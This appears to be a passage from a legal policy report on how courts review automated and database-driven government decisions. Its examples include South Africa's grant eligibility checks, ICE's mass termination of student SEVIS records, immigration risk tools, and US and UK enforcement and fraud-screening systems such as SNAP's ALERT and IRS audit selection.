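South Africa's High Court considered a challenge to the eligibility checks for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in 2020 as emergency support during the pandemic and later became a monthly payment of 370 rand, about $20, for working-age adults with almost no income. People had to apply online. The social security agency then compared their details with government databases and looked for money entering their bank accounts, without using AI predictions.

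The checks could easily reject people who were poor enough to qualify. If an applicant received 700 rand from her sister for food, the deposit could put her above the monthly income limit of 624 rand, even if the money was a loan or was meant for the whole family. An old employment record could disqualify someone who had since lost the job. Applicants could appeal, but the rules did not let them submit new evidence, so an appeal could repeat the original mistake.

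The Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations directly. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them, holding that the online-only application, the automated checks and the limits on appeals violated the constitutional right to social assistance. South Africa's constitution lets groups sue in the public interest, and the challengers did not first have to take one applicant's refusal through every level of appeal, as a Medicare patient normally would. The court could examine the rules behind thousands of refusals together.

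The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa this normally suspends a court's order, so the ruling did not immediately end the checks on applicants. The case still shows a weakness in the argument for requiring people to appeal within an agency first. Such an appeal lets the agency correct a database error only if the applicant can present evidence that the database is wrong.

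## Immigration: database matches, risk scores and visa triage

In the spring of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked the records of thousands of foreign students as "terminated" after finding their names in a police database. This database match involved no AI and no score. But when students sued, the government argued that the "terminated" entry was only a signal for someone else to follow up, and it could make the same argument about a predictive tool.

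The records were in SEVIS, the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System, which ICE and universities use to track foreign students. A visa lets a student travel to the border and ask to enter the country. F-1 status lets the student stay, and it normally lasts as long as the student keeps studying or does approved practical training afterward, even if the visa expires.

### A police database and 1.3 million students

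Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), explained the screening to Judge Ana Reyes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Over two to three weeks, 10 to 20 federal employees and some contractors ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) database and got more than 16,000 hits. After checking identities, they sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas. Other students on the lists had no valid visa to revoke.

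ICE then terminated the SEVIS records. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, decided on March 18, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a government witness's estimate that ICE's student program had terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May 2025. The program had started about six terminations in 2024 and had historically acted only in emergencies, such as when a school reported that a student was threatening to kill a teacher.

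Emails show how quickly the agencies handled one batch of names. At 4:58 p.m. on April 1, Watson sent the State Department 735 names for review and "any action deemed appropriate." The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day with two lists. It asked how DHS wanted it to prioritize revocations for students with valid visas, and it asked DHS to terminate the SEVIS status of students without them. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS division chief told staff to terminate the SEVIS status of everyone on both lists, although the State Department had requested this only for students without valid visas. Reason's *Trump's Mass Cancellation of Student Visas* describes a ruling in which a federal judge in California attributed the 15-minute decision to the State Department, but according to the emails that Reyes read out, DHS made it.

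Watson called the screening a "case-by-case review" and said his staff had sorted the database matches by charge and outcome. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* notes that it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone. The California judge concluded from Watson's testimony that the only individual check was whether the student was the person in the police database.

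That check seems to have worked fairly well. A later quality review found 23 false matches, few compared with the thousands of terminations. But even a correct match was little evidence that a student had broken the terms of F-1 status. Watson agreed that the NCIC database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted. Under the regulations, a crime ends a student's status only if the student is convicted of a crime of violence that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

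Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, was in the database because of a shoplifting charge. Prosecutors had dropped it in 2023 after she completed a course and community service, and the spreadsheet the agencies exchanged listed the charge as "DISMISSED". Akshar Patel's reckless driving citation was also dismissed, and his lawyers said he had disclosed it to the government at least twice. A more accurate matching system would still have flagged both of them.

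### The government's "red flag" argument

Bushireddy's university told her that ICE had terminated her record for "otherwise failing to maintain status," and added that a criminal records check had identified her, that she had lost her visa, or both. She had received no warning and had no chance to respond. A lawyer who represented about 125 students told Reyes that none of them had received notice beforehand.

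In court, the government argued that terminating a SEVIS record did not end a student's status. It said that only an immigration judge or the agency that handles immigration applications could generally do that, so the students had been lawfully present all along. It described the termination as a "red flag" that might lead a university or another agency to look into the case. If the government was right, the termination had no legal consequences and failed the second half of the finality test.

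According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Patel v. Lyons*, Reyes ordered ICE on April 15, 2025, to say whether it had terminated Patel's status and whether the change to his record affected that status. Two weeks later, the government's lawyer answered that Patel was in the country lawfully and had been when ICE terminated his record. Reyes asked why, in that case, ICE had not just written to the universities about the matches.

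The lawyer also conceded that the reason ICE had entered for Patel was "not necessarily the right one." Staff had to choose a reason from a drop-down list. He said he had no firsthand information, but guessed that someone had picked "failing to maintain status" because it was the only option with a box for typing in details of the police record. If he was right, ICE accused thousands of people of violating their status because of the layout of a form, when it had intended only to flag them. But the students and universities had to act on the entry they were given, and a DHS website said that a student terminated for a status violation must apply for reinstatement or leave immediately.

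### Why the terminations were final

Reyes ruled for Patel on February 27, 2026, and Sooknanan adopted her reasoning in *Bushireddy* three weeks later. Both applied the two-part test from *Bennett* and *Hawkes*.

The first half of the finality test was easily met. Sooknanan called the thoroughness of ICE's decision-making "questionable" but said that the process had ended with the termination, because the agency had no further step to take and the student had none to request. A hasty decision can therefore still be final, and an agency that acts on a match within 15 minutes cannot avoid review by pointing out how little it considered.

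The second half of the test depended on what termination did to a student. Sooknanan relied on the rule that students who fail to maintain status must leave the country, and on the DHS website, which said they lose permission to work and ICE may investigate whether they have left. The State Department's manual describes SEVIS as "the definitive record" of a student's status. The government first told her that the website was wrong, then that it might be correct, and the page was still online when she ruled. She also asked why ICE had carried out mass terminations if they had no effect on anyone's status.

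Other evidence showed that institutions treated the entry as settling the matter. The South Dakota School of Mines told Priya Saxena, who had nearly finished her doctorate, that she could not graduate, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota in *Saxena v. Noem* (2026). The California judge cited a notice in which the agency that handles immigration applications proposed to refuse a student's work visa because the SEVIS record showed that the student's F-1 status had ended. An agency cannot easily argue that an entry is only a flag when its sister agency cites that entry as a reason to refuse someone a visa.

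The government's position has a serious formal argument behind it. The regulations list the ways F-1 status can end, and a name match is not among them, so arguably ICE had no power to end anyone's status this way and therefore had not done it. But accepting that argument would make an action harder to review the further it strayed from the agency's legal powers. The courts looked instead at what ICE had declared about the students and what followed from the declaration.

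By the time of *Bushireddy*, every court that had considered the question had found the terminations final. In *Mashatti v. Lyons*, decided on July 9, 2026, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia answered the claim that termination didn't affect status with one word, "Horsefeathers!" These rulings come from trial courts, which don't bind one another, but they agree with the Third Circuit's decision on student terminations in *Fang*.

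The government also argued that the students were really complaining about inaccurate records, which belonged under the Privacy Act, a law that lets people ask agencies to correct their files. Only U.S. citizens, permanent residents and citizens of certain designated countries can sue under the Act. India is not a designated country, so Bushireddy would have had no remedy. Sooknanan added that Bushireddy was objecting to the effects of a change ICE had made intentionally, not to a clerical error.

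### Why the decision was arbitrary

Once a court accepted that it could review the terminations, the government had little left to argue. The administrative record in *Bushireddy* consisted of a few emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet. ICE did not dispute that it had treated the plaintiff's appearance in the database as a failure to maintain status. But her shoplifting charge was a misdemeanor that had been dismissed, so it was not a conviction, and the offense was neither a crime of violence nor punishable by more than a year in prison. All of this was clear from the database entry ICE had used.

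Under the APA, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. ICE had found only that a name appeared in a database, and nothing in the record connected that fact to any ground for ending status. Leon's case was slightly different because, when ICE made the match, it had not looked up the outcome of Manoj Mashatti's drunk-driving charge and did not know that a court had dismissed it. ICE still lost, as it did where it already had the exonerating fact.

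Human review would not have made these decisions lawful if the reviewer had checked only whether the match was correct. An agency using a predictive score could make the same mistake if its staff confirmed that the score belonged to the right person but didn't ask whether it proved anything legally relevant. Sooknanan barred the government from terminating Bushireddy's record for any reason not found in a statute or regulation.

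### Restoring the records did not end the lawsuits

After courts across the country issued emergency orders, ICE retroactively restored all the records it had terminated under the initiative. It announced a new policy on April 26, 2025, and then asked judges to dismiss the cases as moot because the students had their records back.

A defendant who stops doing something after being sued has a heavy burden to show that it is "absolutely clear" the conduct could not reasonably be expected to happen again, and that the effects of the original violation are gone. In *Hinge v. Lyons* (2026), Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that ICE had shown neither. A senior official had declared that ICE had "no plans" to terminate the records again on the basis of the same police entries. Walton contrasted this with an earlier case in which an agency's declaration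 had used words such as "required" and "mandates." ICE remained free to change its plans, and the declaration did not cover a different arrest or traffic stop that might produce a new match.

The April policy offered students no more security. It allowed termination on "evidence" that a student had failed to comply with their status but did not specify what evidence was enough, and it disclaimed any intention to create enforceable rights. ICE said it could not delete the history of a SEVIS record, so students' terminations would remain visible. Many of the students also still had no visa.

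In May 2025, Sooknanan denied Bushireddy a preliminary injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. The government had sworn that Bushireddy's record was restored and that she was in lawful status, so she could not show the irreparable harm needed for emergency relief. Those assurances were not enough to end the case ten months later, when the question was whether ICE might do something similar again.

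The relief a claimant requests can also matter. The government relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling that a man's challenge to his placement on the No Fly List became moot after officials removed him and promised not to put him back based on the same information. But that man had said he was not seeking an injunction or a declaration of his rights, while the students asked for orders covering the future. Someone suing over a scoring tool has reason to do the same, because an agency can correct one score much more easily than it can promise never to use the faulty method again.

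Relief must still be limited to the harm the plaintiff sued over. In *Saxena*, the court agreed to drop a requirement that the government give the plaintiff 15 days' notice before terminating her record again, because it would have covered terminations on new and unrelated grounds.

### Visa revocations

The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked after the same matches. The affected students could stay and study, but if they went home, they would need a new visa to return. Many sued only over their SEVIS records, because visa decisions are much harder to challenge in court.

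That protection has two sources. Federal law lets the State Department revoke a visa at any time, at its discretion, and bars judicial review except in deportation proceedings where the revocation is the only ground for removal. A student would have to wait for the government to try to deport her before a judge could consider the revocation. Under an older doctrine, consular nonreviewability, courts generally won't hear challenges to a consular officer's final decision on a visa application. A student who is refused a replacement visa may have no way to show that the refusal rested on the same dismissed charge.

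Under this doctrine, finality can hurt a visa applicant. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that consular officers formally "refuse" many applications while they wait for more information or run further checks. Most courts have held that such a refusal is not final, so the applicant can ask a judge to order a decision if the delay is unreasonable. Some courts have held that it is final and that they cannot intervene. The applicant therefore argues that the agency hasn't finished deciding, while the government argues that the formal refusal was its decision.

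The April 2025 policy made the limits on visa review more important. ICE's guidance since 2010 had been that a visa revocation alone was not a reason to terminate a student's SEVIS record. Under the new policy, ICE's student program may terminate a record on that basis, with immediate effect. A police match could now lead to a visa revocation, which courts ordinarily will not review, and the government could then use that revocation to justify terminating the record, which courts have been willing to review. The California judge suspected that the government "may be trying to place any future SEVIS terminations beyond judicial review." A student could still challenge the termination by arguing that the regulations do not make losing a visa a ground for ending F-1 status, but her case would be harder than Bushireddy's.

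A group of colleges may have found a way around the limits by challenging the mass revocations as a policy. *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on March 20, 2026, Judge Patti Saris in Boston mostly refused to dismiss the suit, which was brought by the Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration. She relied on two Supreme Court decisions in which limits on reviewing individual immigration decisions did not cover challenges to the practices behind them. The Alliance objected to "a broad policy" of revoking visas because of NCIC hits, not to any one student's revocation. She also found that restoring the SEVIS records had not made the case moot, because the visas were still revoked.

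For visas, a general practice may be easier to challenge than an individual refusal, the reverse of Ruth Keller's position. But the Alliance has only won the right to continue its case, and it still has to prove that the State Department had a policy of revoking visas because of database matches. The department could answer that its officers used their discretion each time. The speed of the replies in the SEVIS emails would be useful evidence against that.

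Students can also challenge the statute itself. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), a court held unconstitutional the provisions that the government had relied on to cancel student visas and start deportation. That case concerned speech on Israel and Gaza rather than police matches, and the same argument would do little to help someone whose only complaint is that the government misread a database.

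### ICE's detention tool

Watson told Reyes that the student initiative was not in writing. His staff had only given the effort a name. A federal court in New York had already dealt with an unwritten immigration policy in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), which involved software that did make recommendations.

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, its officers often have to decide whether to detain or release the person while the case proceeds. Since 2013, they have used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. It applies set rules to information such as criminal history and family ties, rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight, and recommends what to do. Officers and their supervisors can depart from the recommendation. The tool could originally recommend release, but in 2017 ICE limited its recommendations to detention or referral to a supervisor.

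From 2013 to June 2017, ICE released about 47 percent of the people it rated low-risk in the New York area. From then until September 2019, it released about 3 percent. The plaintiffs argued that ICE's New York office had adopted a policy of detaining nearly everyone, even though the law requires an individual decision. ICE denied that such a policy existed.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to win and ordered ICE to make individual decisions. He held that a policy does not have to be written down to be final agency action. Otherwise an agency could escape review by never writing down its decisions. The release figures therefore helped prove both that the policy existed and that officers were treating it as binding.

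They did not show how much the software contributed. ICE edited the tool in the same year that the new Trump administration ordered tougher enforcement, so officers might have stopped releasing people even if the tool had still recommended release. The plaintiffs didn't have to separate the two causes, because they challenged the policy, not the tool. The edit still matters as evidence, because an official can hardly weigh a recommendation for release that the agency has removed from the software.

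*Velesaca* is now more useful on finality than on remedies. In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Supreme Court held that lower courts cannot issue class-wide injunctions against how the government carries out several immigration provisions, including the detention provision Hellerstein applied. A detained person can still seek an order in their own case, but that order would leave the policy in place for everyone else.

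### Canada's Chinook software

Applicants for Canadian visas have an easier route to court. They need permission from the Federal Court, but the court can review a visa refusal, and the main dispute is whether the decision was reasonable. Lawyers have therefore been able to ask whether a person or an algorithm made it.

In 2018, Canada's immigration department built Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to speed up decisions on visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook pulls information from the department's main case system and displays many applications in a single spreadsheet. It also helps officers produce standard wording for refusals. The department says that Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Separately, the department uses machine-learning models to triage some visitor visa applications. The models can approve the eligibility part of the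 simplest cases, though an officer still checks whether the person is admissible. They send the other cases to an officer and can't refuse anyone.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a businessman refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the decision. Justice Henry Brown found that a visa officer had made it. He accepted that software, which he described as artificial intelligence despite the department's position, had assembled some of the material. But he thought that its use did not determine the outcome. A court should read the record and the reasons and ask whether the decision was reasonable, he wrote, and "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance."

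Under this approach, applicants don't have to prove that an officer deferred to a machine, an argument they would often lose. A judge can set aside a refusal if the reasons are a few lines of stock text that ignore the applicant's evidence, whether a person or software wrote them. Bushireddy would probably have won under this test as well.

The weakness of Brown's test is that a reasonable-sounding refusal can hide a poor process. An officer who sees 50 applications in a spreadsheet may never open the documents behind them, and software can supply a plausible explanation afterward. The refusal would fail the test only if that explanation conflicted with something in the file. The test also gives applicants little help against triage, which may leave someone in the slow queue with nothing to challenge except the delay.

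### The Home Office's case-ranking tool

In the United Kingdom, the dispute is about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool used by the Home Office, the interior ministry. It draws on the ministry's records to recommend which immigration cases enforcement staff should act on and what steps to take next.

Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about IPIC through a long freedom-of-information dispute, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. An official could accept a recommendation with a click but had to write an explanation to reject one. The group argued that this encouraged officials to approve whatever the tool suggested. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules to help staff prioritize their work, and that a person reviews every recommendation.

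The Home Office's answer resembles ICE's claim that a SEVIS termination was only a red flag. The answer is more convincing if IPIC only changes the order in which officials open files than if it recommends that they begin removing someone. In the second case, the issue under the UK's rules would be whether officials were meaningfully involved.

Settling that would require override figures like those from Poland's job centers, broken down by the type of action proposed. People whose cases IPIC ranks would struggle to request these figures because they may not know the tool exists.

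## Enforcement: tools that choose whom to inspect or investigate

Enforcement agencies can examine only a small share of the shops, workplaces and tax returns they oversee, and many use software to decide where to look first. A business that a tool selects usually can't go to court until the inspection produces an order, a penalty or a bill. Two Supreme Court decisions largely explain why, although neither involved software.

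### The cost of answering an accusation

During the gasoline shortages of 1973, a senator asked the FTC to report on the oil industry within 30 days. The FTC questioned three officers of the Standard Oil Company of California. On July 18, five days after the senator published the staff report, the FTC charged Standard Oil and seven other companies with unfair competition. Standard Oil sued, alleging that the FTC had given in to political pressure and had no real "reason to believe" that anyone had broken the law, though its statute required one.

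In *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC's complaint against the company was not a final decision. The FTC had decided only that the matter deserved a hearing, where the company could contest every charge. Defending the case would be expensive, but the Court called that burden "different in kind and legal effect" from the burden of a regulation that a business must obey at once. The Court also feared that every company facing a complaint would sue first, making the agency a defendant. A flag from a screening tool comes earlier than a complaint and commits the agency to less.

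The majority said the company could raise its objection later, when it challenged a final order. Justice Stevens thought this later review would not help. If the company won before the FTC, there would be no order to challenge, and if it lost, no court would excuse its violation merely because the FTC had found the evidence after filing its complaint. He still voted against the company, because he believed Congress had never meant courts to review decisions to start proceedings. His prediction fits screening tools well. A shop that a tool wrongly flags and inspectors then clear has no order to challenge, and a shop that did break the law gains little by proving that the tool was unreliable.

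A tool's success rate would probably not change this. In 2015, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of LabMD's suit against the FTC, despite the company's argument that an FTC complaint almost certainly leads to liability. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) for claims that an agency's structure is unconstitutional, but that does not help a company whose only objection is that the agency picked the wrong target.

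### Discretion over whom to pursue

In the other decision, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. An agency has to weigh the strength of the evidence, its chances of success, its other priorities and its budget, and judges are badly placed to reweigh these factors.

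This presumption does not apply when an agency acts against someone. The Court said that such an action "provides a focus for judicial review." A shop owner can therefore challenge a penalty despite *Chaney*, but the finality rule in *Standard Oil* prevents an earlier challenge.

*Chaney* is a bigger obstacle for people who want an inspection. If a dangerous factory gets a low risk score and no inspector comes, a worker there would normally lose a suit over the agency's inaction, unless Congress had told the agency when it must investigate. The Court contrasted the drug law with a union election statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate complaints and sue if the facts warrant. It also left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its duties. A worker could rely on both points if a statute required an agency to investigate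 every complaint and the agency's software discarded any that scored below 0.20.

Another practical reason for agencies to resist early lawsuits is that litigation could reveal how to avoid detection. If the tax authority disclosed that it flagged deductions above 30 percent of income, careful cheats would claim 29 percent. Congress accepted this argument for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), allowing it to withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

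### OSHA's offer to 12,500 workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety law. A directive that took effect on November 25, 1997 (OSHA 1997) combined a system for targeting workplaces that had high injury and illness rates with a program for employers willing to cooperate. OSHA put about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces on a "primary inspection list" and planned a comprehensive inspection of each one before the end of 1999. An employer that joined the program came off the list, and its probability of inspection fell by 70 to 90 percent, which would mean a drop from near certainty to roughly 10 to 30 percent.

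Members had to meet eight requirements. The most important was a safety program that went beyond the law and covered matters such as ergonomics, voluntary industry standards and suppliers' safety recommendations. Business groups sued, and OSHA answered that no one had to join.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), Judge Ginsburg called the voluntary form of OSHA's program "but a veil for the threat it obscures." OSHA did not deny that an inspection, which could last several weeks, might burden an employer as much as a fine. In its directive, OSHA described using the program to "leverage limited OSHA resources," which the court took to mean that OSHA was using its power to inspect as pressure. OSHA also admitted that the program left inspectors in the field no discretion. The court concluded that OSHA had already made its decision and should have sought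 public comment first, and it vacated the directive. Judge Silberman agreed that OSHA should lose and dissented only because he thought the case belonged in a lower court.

The ruling is consistent with *Standard Oil*. The court heard the case under a workplace safety statute with its own rules on review, so it did not apply the usual finality test. The burden also served a different purpose, because OSHA used the prospect of an inspection to get safety measures that no law required, while Standard Oil had to answer a charge that it had broken existing law. The ruling left ordinary targeting in place. Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court* quotes the Secretary of Labor, Alexis Herman, as saying that OSHA would keep sending inspectors to the most dangerous workplaces.

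The court's reasoning could apply to a risk score that people can lower by doing what the agency wants. Suppose a food safety agency inspects every restaurant that scores above 70, and tells owners that a $5,000 camera system, which no regulation requires, will take 30 points off. A restaurant that scores 85 can avoid the inspection by buying the cameras. Because this offer works like OSHA's, the agency would probably have to seek public comment.

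The agency would have a better case if it lowered a restaurant's score only for correcting violations of the existing food code, or if inspectors could skip a restaurant that scored 85 and visit one that scored 40. The D.C. Circuit also suggested that OSHA might have won if its program had merely let employers replace an official inspection with an equivalent one of their own.

This argument is harder to make when the score is secret, because a restaurant can't change its behavior in response to a score it doesn't know about. An agency that explains how to lower the score is therefore more open but takes a greater legal risk. A machine-learning model could also create pressure that nobody planned, for example if consultants discovered that restaurants with cameras tended to score lower. Without a document like OSHA's directive, the owners would struggle to show that the agency was demanding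 anything.

### From unusual transactions to a permanent ban

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, puts benefits on electronic cards that people use in approved shops. A shop commits "trafficking" if it buys benefits for cash, for instance by charging $100 to a card and giving the customer $60 and no food. The Food and Nutrition Service, part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), looks for trafficking with ALERT, a system that scans transactions for suspicious patterns.

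*K & O Food Mart v. United States Department of Agriculture* shows what happens after ALERT flags a store. The agency analyzed the store's transactions from December 2016 to May 2017, compared them with those of similar stores, and visited in June. On July 27 it sent a "charge letter" accusing the owners of trafficking. A store can answer the charge and then ask for a review inside the agency. A store that wants a fine instead of a ban must request it within ten days of receiving the letter, according to a USDA decision on another store.

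One proven instance of trafficking is enough to disqualify a store permanently. The ban starts when the store receives notice. If the store later wins, the government does not have to compensate it for lost sales.

The ALERT flag and the charge letter are probably not final under *Standard Oil*, but the ban is. Congress gave stores an unusually generous form of review, a trial *de novo*, in which a federal court hears the evidence afresh instead of relying on the agency's record. But the store must sue within 30 days and prove that the agency was wrong. In *AJ Mini Market v. United States* (2023), a leading First Circuit case, the agency cited transactions made in quick succession and totals too large for the store's size and stock. The store produced 174 pages of receipts and said that its customers shopped in bulk once or twice a month, after receiving their benefits, but the court upheld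 the ban.

A fresh hearing therefore doesn't remove the software's influence, because the patterns that led to the investigation also serve as evidence of guilt. Federal law allows the agency to rely on transaction data without catching a cashier in the act, so an owner may have to explain purchases that strangers made many months earlier. The store in *Waby v. United States* (2025), a 920-square-foot shop in Providence, took $65,992.74 in 5,559 SNAP transactions over six months. The average was less than $12, so the suspicion depended on unusual transactions within the total.

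In *Euclid Market Inc. v. United States of America* (2021), the Eastern District of Missouri went further and listed a store's high ALERT ranking as "a strong indicator" of trafficking. This was one trial judge's finding of fact, and its logic is weak. If the store ranked high because of its unusual transactions, a court that counts both the transactions and the ranking counts the same evidence twice.

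There may also be no one who can defend the thresholds. The Intercept (2018) reported that a USDA analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade testified that he had no idea who originally set them. A store owner who had lost his SNAP approval told the outlet that the agency never asked him to explain his transactions before charging him.

### The Hazard Ranking System

ALERT's thresholds are secret, but EPA publishes the formula for its Hazard Ranking System, which it uses to decide which polluted sites may need long-term federal attention. The system involves no AI. It gives each site a score from 0 to 100 for each of four ways that contamination can spread or reach people: groundwater, surface water, air, and soil together with vapors entering buildings. EPA squares the four scores, averages the squares and takes the square root. A site that scores 57 for groundwater and 0 for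 everything else gets 28.5 overall.

A site with a total score of 28.5 or more is eligible for the National Priorities List, and listed sites can receive federal Superfund money for long-term cleanup. EPA chose 28.5 because it would yield the list of at least 400 sites that Congress had asked for in 1980, and does not claim that sites become dangerous at that score.

EPA normally inspects a site, calculates the score, proposes the listing for public comment and then publishes its final decision. It doesn't have to list every eligible site, so the score alone has limited consequences. Landowners and companies often fight a listing because it can lower property values and lead to demands for cleanup costs, although the listing itself doesn't order anyone to pay. They have 90 days to challenge the final listing in the D.C. Circuit.

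Because one high score can be enough, a single mistaken finding can put a site on the list. In *Genuine Parts Company v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected the listing of a site in Indianapolis because EPA had treated two layers of groundwater as connected without addressing evidence in its own files that a barrier separated them. The companies could make that argument because they had the formula, the data and the calculation. EPA can be this open because a landowner can't change the geology after reading the formula, whereas a shopkeeper who knew ALERT's thresholds could split a large fraudulent sale into smaller ones.

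### Tax audits and securities investigations

For decades, the IRS has scored tax returns with a secret statistical formula built from the results of earlier audits. In September 2023, it announced that AI had helped it choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. These partnerships had an average of more than $10 billion in assets.

A taxpayer who disagrees with the result of an audit can go to the Tax Court before paying, and the court will decide afresh how much tax is owed. Under *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), the court generally won't examine why the IRS chose the return or what evidence the IRS relied on. Proving that the scoring formula was no better than chance therefore wouldn't generally reduce the tax owed.

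The main exception is for unconstitutional selection. In May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that early findings suggested the agency might be auditing Black taxpayers more often than their share of the population would predict. But someone who challenges an audit as racially discriminatory usually has to prove that officials *intended* to discriminate, and unequal results from a formula that doesn't use race are rarely enough.

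Courts sometimes get involved during an investigation. If a taxpayer refuses to hand over documents, the IRS has to ask a judge to enforce its summons. It must show that the investigation has a legitimate purpose and that the documents may be relevant. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Supreme Court held that taxpayers may question IRS officials about their motives if the taxpayers can point to specific facts that suggest bad faith. A taxpayer probably could not meet this test by showing that a poor model gave them a high score, since an honest mistake is not bad faith.

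Companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission investigates are in much the same position. *Government by Algorithm* described Commission tools that search trading records for signs of insider trading and investment advisers' filings for signs of misconduct. Staff then decide what to investigate. A company can resist a subpoena when the Commission asks a judge to enforce it. The judge will examine the purpose of the investigation and the relevance of the documents, but how the company came to the Commission's attention will seldom matter.

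### Benefit reviews and frozen payments

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The model helps choose which claims staff should review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but researchers warn that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

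The model would select claims for "Targeted Case Reviews." In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect these reviews to reach millions of people in the coming years. Their interviews with 22 claimants raised serious doubts about whether the process can stay fair. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 percent of the claims staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so about four in five reviews found nothing wrong. A better model might spare some of those claimants a review, which is a good reason to test one.

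The department describes the role of AI narrowly. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups such as men and women. The department's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation." The reply included none of the referral or outcome figures that the member had asked for. It also leaves room for a model to select a claim for review and for the reviewer to suspect fraud. The department has also used an algorithm since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for advance payments, as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

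A review is usually a minor burden if the claimant still gets paid, but it is much more serious if the department stops the money first. Stevens's *Risky business* describes a January 2022 debate in which a member of Parliament said that 29 constituents had lost their Universal Credit payments after a Risk Review Team took over their cases. The longest suspension had lasted 11 months. Citizens Advice's *Caught up in the net*, based on research in 2022 and 2023, found that fraud checks typically involved suspending payments. These accounts predate the AI test. Whether the new model has similar effects depends on whether staff keep paying people during a review.

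Claimants in the UK can't appeal a suspension to the benefits tribunal. They can ask the department to lift it, or apply to the High Court for judicial review, which few people without an income can manage unless a charity or legal aid lawyer helps.

US law is less clear about whether a freeze is final. Suppose Ruth Keller had been receiving her benefit for a year when a fraud flag stopped it. The agency would say it was still investigating and had decided nothing. Keller would answer that her rent was due and, relying on *Sackett*, that her payments would stay stopped if nobody took further action. Her argument gets stronger the longer the freeze lasts, and is strongest if no official is working on the case. A court might still prefer to treat the freeze as unreasonable delay and order the agency to decide. A freeze is provisional, whereas Michigan told people they owed money on the basis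 of automated fraud findings.

CMS can suspend payments to a doctor or medical supplier over a credible allegation of fraud. The doctor or supplier can send a written rebuttal but, under the regulations, cannot appeal the suspension. The IRS uses software to hold tax refunds that look suspicious, but a taxpayer can sue for the money if the IRS has not decided the refund claim within six months. A similar deadline for benefits would let someone in Keller's position go to court without proving that the agency had finished deciding.

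## Due process: notice, reasons and a real hearing

Someone whose benefits stop because of an automated fraud finding may be able to sue without relying on the APA. The Fifth Amendment bars federal agencies, and the Fourteenth bars states, from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without "due process of law," which usually means adequate notice and a fair chance to respond. A due-process claim is separate from APA finality. Claimants usually sue state officials under Section 1983, which allows money damages.

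A court first asks whether the claimant has a protected interest. People generally have a property interest in a benefit they already receive if the law entitles them to it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant like Ruth Keller has one. Many appeals courts have held that applicants do when the agency must pay everyone who qualifies.

The court then asks whether the government took that interest away. A flag that only prompts an official to open a file usually deprives no one of anything, even if it is wrong. If there was a deprivation, the court decides what procedure the government owed. Due process covers decisions about individuals, so Keller could demand a chance to dispute her wage records, but the program office did not owe her a hearing before it chose a 0.70 cut-off for everyone.

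### Weighing the cost of a safeguard

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let George Eldridge sue before he had finished his disability appeals, but then ruled against him. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. In Eldridge's case, it accepted a written exchange before disability benefits ended because recipients were not necessarily poor, the decisions rested mostly on medical reports, and he could get a full hearing and back pay later.

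The Court weighed three factors: how much the interest at stake mattered to the person, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk of error under the existing procedure, along with how much another safeguard would reduce that risk.

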